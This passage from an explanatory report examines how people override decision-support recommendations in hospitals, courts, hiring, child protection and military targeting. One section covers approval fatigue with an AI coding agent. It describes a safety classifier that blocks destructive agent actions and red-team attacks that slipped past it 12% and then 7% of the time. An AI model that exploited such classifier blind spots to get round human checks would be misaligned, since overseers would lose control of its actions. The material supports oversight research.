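| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust the dose | 35 | 21 (60.0%) |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 78 | 63 (80.8%) |
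| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | 70 (87.5%) |

When prescribers chose "other" and typed nothing, the notes usually contained a plausible reason for the override. But when they promised to monitor the patient, they ordered the necessary test in time in only about a third of cases. Of the 496 overrides, 214 (43%) were both appropriate and supported by the chart. The sample came from the most frequent overriders, so other prescribers may have done better.

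Records from two hospitals in Riyadh contain even less information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides between June 2015 and December 2017. Physicians chose the menu option "no overridden reason selected" 37.7% of the time and "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place, another 43.3% of the time. They typed an explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

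A recorded override may also be a postponement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study, followed an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Physicians overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These could all be good reasons to wait, but the Boston charts suggest that many such promises are not kept.

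An employer that used these menus to judge which staff override well would mostly reward people for picking respectable reasons. An insurer would have the same problem if it asked the claims reviewer to justify every refusal from a list of five reasons.

### Judging drug warnings afterwards

Researchers usually ask pharmacists or physicians to judge whether overrides were right by checking a sample of charts against written criteria. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, these experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For warnings about drug interactions alone, the range was 0% to 95%. In two of the studies, conducted in intensive care in 2016 and 2017, the experts approved none of the interaction overrides in one and 82% in the other. Differences in the warnings or the criteria could explain much of such a gap, so these percentages are weak evidence about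 physicians in general.

Inappropriate overrides did have consequences. In all five studies that looked at harm from the drugs, such overrides increased it.

At two hospitals in Riyadh, two pharmacists judged 79.5% of 307 overrides appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most types of warning, although four in five warnings at the hospitals concerned duplicate drugs. A physician who combined tablets of different strengths to prescribe 9 mg of warfarin could trigger several duplicate-drug warnings, and overriding them was usually right. But the pharmacists approved only 23 of 37 overrides of drug-allergy warnings. If that sample was typical, about 4,200 of the hospitals' 11,122 drug-allergy overrides were inappropriate, a tiny share of all overrides but among the most dangerous.

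### Alert fatigue

People who see many false or trivial warnings tend to stop reading them, including the important ones. This is alert fatigue. How quickly it sets in probably depends on the positive predictive value of the warnings, which is the share of them that are correct:

positive predictive value = correct alerts / (correct alerts + false alerts).

Suppose a sepsis alert appears for 80% of patients who have sepsis and 10% of those who do not. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The same software performs very differently on two wards with 1,000 patients each:

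| | Ward where 2% have sepsis | Ward where 10% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 16 | 80 |
| False alerts | 98 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 47% |

On the first ward, a nurse who closes all 114 alerts without reading them misses 16 patients with sepsis. An expert who later judged each override would still call 98 of the 114 (86%) appropriate, because those patients did not have sepsis. A high share of appropriate overrides may therefore come from staff who judge each alert well or from staff who no longer read the alerts. To distinguish the two, a hospital has to check how staff responded to the correct alerts.

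Fatigue can also make a less sensitive alert more useful. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold on the first ward, so that the software detects 12 of the 20 patients with sepsis instead of 16, but produces only 20 false alerts. If nurses acted on every alert, they would help four fewer patients. But if they act on half of the correct alerts when most alerts are false, and on 90% under the stricter setting, the number of patients they help rises from 8 to about 11.

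The San Diego nurses, who received few sepsis alerts and answered nearly all of them, fit this pattern. By contrast, the Riyadh system produced 323 warnings for every 100 drugs that physicians ordered for inpatients, and physicians overrode 93.6% of the warnings. The two systems differ in so many other ways that the number of alerts alone may not explain the gap.

An override can also be a sensible response to a duplicate message or a known exception. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, therefore recommends that managers track response times, reasons for overrides and patient outcomes as well as the override rate.

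### AI alerts in hospitals and clinics

AI systems can reduce the number of warnings by learning which prescriptions are unusual. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports on MedGuard, a machine-learning system that checks whether a drug fits the patient's recorded diagnoses. MedGuard raised an alert on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and physicians accepted 56.55% of the alerts. An earlier system of this kind, MedAware, raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions on a hospital ward, and physicians accepted 43% of them.

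These acceptance rates are higher than those for most older warnings, but accepting a MedGuard alert could mean just adding a missing diagnosis to the record. A physician may be more willing to do that than to give up a drug she has chosen. The study also had no comparison group, and an accepted alert is not necessarily correct.

Data on real overrides are still scarce. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 review of 50 studies, found only 12 of live use in health care. Four studies reported override rates, which ranged from 12% to 38%. Hospitals whose staff ignored the software may have been less likely to publish, so the true range could be wider.

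False alarms remain a problem even for accurate AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, many radiologists named false alarms as a major practical obstacle to using software that detects bleeding in the brain. Like the nurse on the first ward, they were checking for something rare, since few of the scans they read showed a bleed.

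One alternative is to give advice only when staff ask for it. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, did this with an early assistant based on a language model. Clinicians asked for feedback on a visit and made all the decisions themselves. This avoids interrupting them, but a clinician who is confident in a wrong decision has no reason to ask.

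### Physician review in the Utah pilots

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, and physicians review fewer of its decisions as the pilot proceeds. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions after the AI has made them, and after that checks only a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

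ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes two other new pilots, one for renewing prescriptions and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment.

The physician can refuse a prescription before the patient receives it only in the first stage. Afterwards, she can correct it or change the system for later patients. The pharmacist is the last professional who can stop a harmful prescription in time.

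A hundred patients are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the physician finds no harmful prescription among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). After 500 patients without one, the upper limit is about 0.6%. These figures assume that she notices every harmful prescription, which is less likely if she has just approved dozens of good ones.

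Sampling catches repeated errors better than isolated ones. If she checks one prescription in ten, she has a 90% chance of missing a single harmful one. But if the software makes the same mistake with 22 patients, her sample has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. For acne creams, where most mistakes do limited harm, the state may reasonably accept the delay in catching a repeated error. The same three stages would be much riskier for a drug that can kill with one dose.

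### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how trained staff respond to wrong recommendations at work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 calls to the county's child abuse and neglect hotline. For each call, a worker decides whether to open an investigation. A wrong decision can distress a family needlessly or leave a child in danger.

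In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that predicts, for every child in a case, whether another call will follow and whether the authorities will remove the child from home. It turns the predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest. If a child's predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the case receives a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

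The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, for instance for a family's history with public services. Information about the adults in a case also changed over time. The researchers recalculated the scores with corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far off, and some cases had wrongly received or wrongly lacked the mandatory label.

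| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label that was due to a wrong score | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
| Score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |

Workers were less likely to follow a mandatory label when it was wrong, even though ignoring it meant going to a supervisor. They did better still when the score was too low. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was shown, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

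They did take the tool into account. After its introduction, they still investigated about 45% of calls, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the cases that deserved a mandatory label according to the corrected data, up from 58% before.

Besides seeing the score, the workers had heard the call or read what the caller said, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the extra information and the experience both probably helped, but they could not vary either to test this. Staff who start after such a tool is introduced may never acquire the same skill.

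The tool gave no explanation for its scores. A list of its inputs might have exposed the fault, since a worker who knew a family had a long history would have seen that history listed as zero. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, explanations made people less likely to open all the documents.

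Workers could have produced these results without noticing that any score was wrong. A worker who based her decision mainly on a worrying call would have investigated a dangerous case whatever the software showed. This useful safeguard depends on her getting information independently of the system.

The corrected score is also only a prediction, so some overrides that look correct may have been mistakes. The researchers had one independent check, which covered only the families that workers investigated. When workers investigated a case with a displayed score of 11–15 that was too low, the county went on to provide services to the family in more than half of these cases, compared with 15% for other cases in that range. Workers also still investigated 57% of the cases with a wrong mandatory label, and they screened out about a third of all cases with the label, many of which may have deserved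 it.

In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its risk assessment tool so that it never recommended releasing anyone. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) finds that releases fell from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions. Officers kept following recommendations to detain people almost as often as before. When they ordered a release against the tool's advice, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

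Unless the people in custody had suddenly changed too, officers were now detaining people they would previously have released. ICE made the change deliberately and supervisors backed it, so officers may have read the new recommendations as an instruction. The fault in Allegheny, by contrast, was an accident that nobody wanted workers to follow. According to Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*, earlier changes in 2014 had also reduced overrides, from nearly 22% of the tool's decisions in its first year to 7.6%. The tool may have improved, or it may just have moved closer to what officers already did.

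### Judges who overrode a risk score

The best evidence against encouraging refusals comes from bail hearings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. The law required the judges to release most defendants before trial and to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence. An algorithm scored these risks and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

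Comparing judges with the algorithm is difficult because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both assess defendants equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore held the number of releases constant. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss a hearing or face a new arrest. If only 14 would have done so had she released the 80 with the lowest scores, her own choices made the decisions less accurate.

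On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random ones. The 10% who did better than the algorithm also made fairer decisions.

### Managers who overrode a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern among managers at 15 firms that hire for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but the 445 managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while leaving a better-rated one without a job.

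Half of the workers left within 99 days, so the firms cared about how long people stayed. Workers stayed 6% to 7% less time if their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. Firms sometimes hired a passed-over applicant later, which allowed a more direct comparison. Green applicants who were passed over and hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants the manager had chosen first. At the firms that measured output, exceptions did not bring in more productive workers either.

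Other studies have had similar results. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues, who found that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat could not be justified by anything measurable in how patients respond to treatment. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, an experiment published in 2026, clinicians who disagreed with an AI were right 31.7% of the time when they rejected its diagnosis and 95.9% of the time when they accepted it.

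If these results are typical, telling people to trust their doubts would do more harm than good.

### Replies to the case against overrides

Much of this evidence depends on outcomes that nobody observed. When judges detained defendants against the algorithm's advice, those defendants had no chance to miss a hearing, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Without assumptions about that behavior, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

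Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's nearly random assignment of cases to judges. If one judge releases almost everyone below a certain score, her cases show how that whole group behaves. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers compared judges with different release rates and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Several ways of doing this gave similar results, so the finding is fairly convincing, though it still depends on an estimate.

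Hoffman and colleagues' hiring records showed whom managers hired but not who had been offered a job. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned down the job would seem to have ignored the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as hires, when this was less likely to have happened.

A second reply is that these studies measure average performance when the algorithms work as intended, whereas in Allegheny the staff made up for a fault. But keeping discretion as protection against faults can itself do harm. Suppose judges' discretion raises misconduct by 2.4 percentage points while the software works and lowers it by 10 points while the software is broken (the second number is invented). Discretion would then reduce misconduct overall only if the software were broken more than about 19% of the time.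 Checking the software's inputs automatically would probably be a better safeguard, unless a fault could do far more damage than missed hearings.

The judges also had little time or information. They generally decided from a written report before they saw the defendant, and hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, could listen to a caller and search a family's records. The judges' poor overrides therefore do not show that people with more time and information would do as badly.

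Judges also have their own reasons for following or rejecting a recommendation. The economist Alex Albright studied bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation only some of the time. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. This fits the idea that judges will risk a lenient decision if they can later cite the algorithm to defend it.

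Public pressure can make judges less likely to override some recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct changed little, so the added scrutiny did not make the judges' decisions more accurate.

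### Approving what software agents do

Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, carries out programming tasks in many steps. By default, it asked users to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

The 97% approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. If 99% of commands were harmless, someone who approved 97% would have refused some harmless ones. To measure attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which the agent did not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about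 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

A classifier, a second AI system that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. These included 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier had let through, so blocking every command that either of them rejected would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Many users had already stopped reviewing some or all requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all requests, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that allowed certain commands automatically. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

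In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The classifier allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

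Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since agents that rarely stop are more useful to its customers. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they would not have lost their own files through a mistake. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have given the agent different work from those who chose the classifier.

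The announcement gives no figure for how often the classifier blocks safe commands. A classifier can also have blind spots that an attacker learns to exploit. When the company Apollo Research tested this classifier with invented attacks, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, even though people in a test missed 86% of dangerous commands. Someone who receives one important request a day may review it more carefully than someone receiving her sixtieth in an afternoon. Users rejected 39% of plans, so they were evidently reading at least some of them. Plans arrive less often than requests to run commands, and users can compare them with what they wanted.

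### What set good overriders apart

Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar kinds of defendants. They also had similar political affiliations and years of experience. The one clear difference in their backgrounds was that the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The good judges and the others differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the information that the algorithm did have. The good judges did better than their imitation, so the extra information was helping them. The other judges did worse than their imitation, which means they would have made better decisions by applying their usual habits consistently to the algorithm's information and ignoring the rest.

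Weaker judges gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants without reducing misconduct. In a survey, they reported paying more attention to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges reported paying more attention to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail.

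Extra information therefore helps only people who know how much weight to give it. The Allegheny workers had learned to read family records before they saw a score, and the nurse with the asthma patient likewise knows how the inhaler affects a pulse. A claims reviewer who refused a recommendation because the patient's name reminded her of last week's disaster would also be using extra information, but it would make her decisions worse.

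Experienced physicians do not always do the follow-up they promise when they override. In Boston, staff physicians, the more experienced group, made 61.3% of the overrides without the promised follow-up but only 31.1% of those with it.

Employers would find it hard to limit overrides to staff who have proved good at them. The bail study covered about 600 cases per judge, and its estimates were still generally too imprecise to identify which judges overrode the algorithm well. Few hospitals or insurers could do better, especially if they never learn what would have happened to the people affected by an override. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching all judges to concentrate on the relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as a defendant's finances when setting bail. Nobody has yet tested whether such teaching would make poor overriders good at it.

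## Case reports from military targeting

Armed forces do not publish how often officers reject a target that software has proposed, or how often those officers turn out to be right. Outsiders learn about these decisions from journalists, monitoring groups and leaked findings, which cover a few cases in detail.

### From a proposed target to a strike

American doctrine divides targeting into six phases, which Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* lists as the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessment of the results. A proposed target goes through several checks during these phases. The table lists the checks in rough order, with what the person at each one is likely to see.

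| Check | Who could refuse | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Intelligence analyst | Images, intercepted messages, database entries and any software recommendation |
| Validation | Targeting officers | The target file, plus recent images if they ask for them |
| No-strike list | Targeting staff | Whether the site matches a hospital, school or other protected place that someone has entered |
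| Civilian-harm estimate | Civilian-harm specialists | The weapon's effects, nearby buildings and an estimate of who is there |
| Legal review | Military lawyer | The file and the estimate, seldom the raw intelligence |
| Command approval | Commander | A summary, the legal advice and the target's military value |
| Execution | Aircrew, ship's crew or ground commander | Live video in some cases, only coordinates in others |

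Seven checks protect less than their number suggests when everyone works from the same file, because the checks are not independent. If they were independent and each caught half of all mistakes, fewer than 1% would get through. But if an analyst has recorded a school as a barracks, it will probably be missing from the no-strike list, the harm estimate will leave out the children, and the lawyer will find a lawful target. Just Security makes this point about legal review, which would not have exposed the error in the Minab case described below.

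International law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. The duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders is little help when a civilian site has been misidentified, because an order to strike it does not look unlawful to someone whose file lists it as a naval base.

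### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation of Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used early in the Gaza war to mark people as suspected militants. The investigation relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a check of several hundred marked people found the system was right about 90% of the time, and that the military then let staff act on its list without examining the underlying intelligence.

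One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The main check was whether the person was a man. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the investigation's description of these officers as a "rubber stamp".

Checking for a man's voice or name exposes a mistake only when the system has marked a woman. The errors reportedly included relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name, and 20 seconds is not enough to discover either. Suppose the system wrongly marks 100 of 1,000 people and five of those 100 are women (the five is invented). The check would still leave 95 wrong targets. Giving officers five minutes per target would not have helped much unless they could also see why the system had marked each person.

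With a 10% error rate and no way to tell which recommendations are wrong, the threshold rule implies that refusing them all is better than approving them all if killing the wrong person is more than nine times as bad as letting a real militant go for the time being. The case for refusing is stronger if we also count the family members and neighbours whom a strike on a home may kill.

The Israeli military rejected this account and denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described its software as a tool for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides could be partly right, because officers may not always have carried out the required examination. Without records of individual approvals, outsiders can't establish how common the 20-second check was.

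### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

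The school building had once been part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and it had its own public entrances. Later satellite images showed a sports field and brightly painted walls. The school had a website and appeared in business listings. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still listed the building as part of the base.

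An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting. Colleagues reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. The analyst did what an implementer should do at the first step of a refusal, but the correction never reached anyone planning a strike.

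In 2025, the Pentagon lost a second safeguard that could have caught the error. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, under which planners were to map where civilians were and analyse the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and that the team at Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, had gone from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike.

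Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that, in the weeks before the war, the military added hundreds of locations to its lists of potential targets, each with large amounts of intelligence to review. Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese state-media summary of CNN's reporting, adds that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets. Analysts used their limited time to update the files on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened US forces. They left many lower-priority files unchanged, some with information ten years old.

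That was a reasonable order of work, because launchers move and one that survives the first wave can kill people within the hour. But old information about a fixed building is a good reason to postpone striking it. The base in Minab would still have been there the next day, although the people and equipment in it might have left.

Staff also had warnings, in both the old target database and its replacement, that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these as alerts in the platform staff use to develop targets. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, for "expediency" according to two sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

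According to CNN's sources, the warnings concerned the age of the information and did not reveal that one of the buildings was a school. If a large share of the files carried the same warning, it would have done little to distinguish the dangerous ones, and commanders may have dismissed it, as physicians dismiss drug alerts they see many times a day. A warning on many files is still a reason to slow down, but only people with authority over the timetable could do that.

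US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir's Maven Smart System helped them assemble lists of proposed targets in minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the file on Minab. They may have believed the intelligence was being checked when it wasn't. If so, they made an error of omission, like the students whose prescribing software gave no warning.

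The number of targets did not by itself make checking impossible. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Carefully comparing old and new images could take several times as long, but staff could have checked fixed sites in the weeks before the war.

At least two more people or groups could have stopped the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers normally check such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has established whether they asked, and they had little reason to without a newer image beside the old one. The Decoder also mentions optional vetting of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable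 to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command did the vetting.

The last opportunity to refuse came after the first missile hit. Just Security's analysis reports three missiles, while the UN mission counted two. If the crew had programmed them all in advance, nobody had a decision left to make. Anyone who could still have held back a later missile would have needed to learn within minutes that there were children in the building.

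### Competing explanations

In March 2026 officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and spoke of "human error in wartime" (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Albergotti's sources agreed. They thought the base had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that AI mainly helped find unknown or moving targets. They also thought AI might have prevented the strike, since searching the internet or comparing satellite images could have revealed the school.

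Bloomberg later reported a larger role for software. Its sources said that Maven recommended the site for the first day and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

Reports also conflict about the role of Claude, the Anthropic AI model that worked with Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried in the Oman Observer, states that Claude does not directly create targets.

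These explanations are largely compatible. Staff failed to correct the record, Maven may then have put the site on the list for the first day, and other staff assumed that Maven would catch outdated information. Just Security suggests that software could have given the mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". Erfan's headline is that the Pentagon blames AI, but the officials it relies on named AI as one cause among several.

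It is harder to say whether the missiles would have hit the school without Maven. If the base was already on an old list, planners might have chosen it anyway. But with fewer targets on the first day, they might have had time to look at it properly.

The Pentagon's own findings could help, but it has not released them. An officer from outside Central Command submitted the report of an independent inquiry in April. According to Cohen's sources, leaders did not order the standard further review by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. The sources also said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed, so commanders who were still launching strikes could not learn from them.

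The report was still unpublished on 23 October, and Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* notes that the military had not formally accepted responsibility, although Central Command's commander testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security's earlier analysis had doubted this, because the crime requires intent and nobody in the chain appeared to have known about the school. It considered dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. These judgements depend on what commanders knew, and the best evidence of that may be in the inquiry's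 interviews.

### What the military changed

By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian or military use. The military also added more publicly available information and tightened its rules for refreshing targets before a strike. According to Erfan, Palantir says the new functions are meant to find problems "that human review missed".

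Maven still cannot correct the official database. An analyst who finds a school where the database lists a barracks must make sure someone changes the entry, or the building may reappear on a later target list.

The new flags will also bring false alarms, which will probably outnumber the correct flags if few proposed targets have become civilian sites, like the sepsis alerts on the ward where the disease was rare. An officer who holds back every flagged target until someone has checked a recent image will then delay many sound strikes to protect a few civilian sites. The delay is usually worth it for fixed buildings, but if the target is a launcher about to fire, waiting could also get people killed.

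Flags work only if someone has to act on them. If Maven had flagged the Minab file in February, commanders who approved strikes despite the database warnings might have approved this one too. A rule that nobody can strike a flagged fixed site without a recent image would protect people even when the commander is in a hurry. It would also block strikes in the rare case where waiting is worse, so it would need an exception and a named person accountable for using it.

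### A Chinese ship, stopped in time

In spring 2026 an intelligence report wrongly warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the report circulated across the US military and led to plans to intercept the ship. According to the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), officials called off the operation, with military planes already in the air, after working out that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

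This is one of the few reported cases in which people stopped a harmful action based on AI output. It would be useful to know who first doubted the report, what made them doubt it, and how they got the operation stopped, but none of this is public. The first person to doubt it may have been a sceptical officer who asked for the original documents, another analyst with better information, or someone carrying out a routine check. Each possibility would support a different safeguard.

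It is also unclear how the analyst used the chatbot. Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but showing it would require knowing that the analyst overlooked contrary evidence or failed to look for any. In the same article, Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, points out that poor analysts have always failed to say where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

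If that is right, the people who received the report were in a worse position than the analyst, who at least knew that a chatbot had helped. A commander reading a finished intelligence report might not know this, and would then have no reason to apply any caution he had learned about AI. If reports labelled the claims that depend on AI and linked to the original document, the next reader could check them.

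The ship and school cases differ in ways that may have mattered. Planners were considering one ship, while on 28 February they had more than 1,000 targets. Boarding a Chinese vessel could have provoked another nuclear power, so more senior people may have examined the evidence. Aircraft can also turn back, whereas a crew may have little time to recall a missile. These explanations are guesses from two cases, and luck may also have played a part, since the ship operation was already far advanced when someone stopped it.

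One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the false report "almost started a war". The ship's actual cargo and destination are unknown, and so is how China would have reacted. Central Command did not immediately comment.

Keating compares such cases with that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. Petrov was right, and he is the usual example of why a person should have the final say. His case also shows how much depends on the individual, because the same override would have been catastrophic if the missiles had been real.

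### A person in every decision

In 2024, the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

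Even a binding version might have changed little in the cases above. Israeli officers reportedly approved Lavender's targets. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision on Minab. People wrote, circulated and acted on the report about the Chinese ship. Requiring human involvement does not determine how long people have to decide, what evidence they see, or whether they can stop the action. Witnesses at a September congressional hearing made a similar point, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

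A human decision still has some value, because it gives a court or parliament someone to question and leaves the possibility that someone will refuse. It also rules out a system that selects and attacks targets with nobody able to intervene.

### Does AI support spare civilians?

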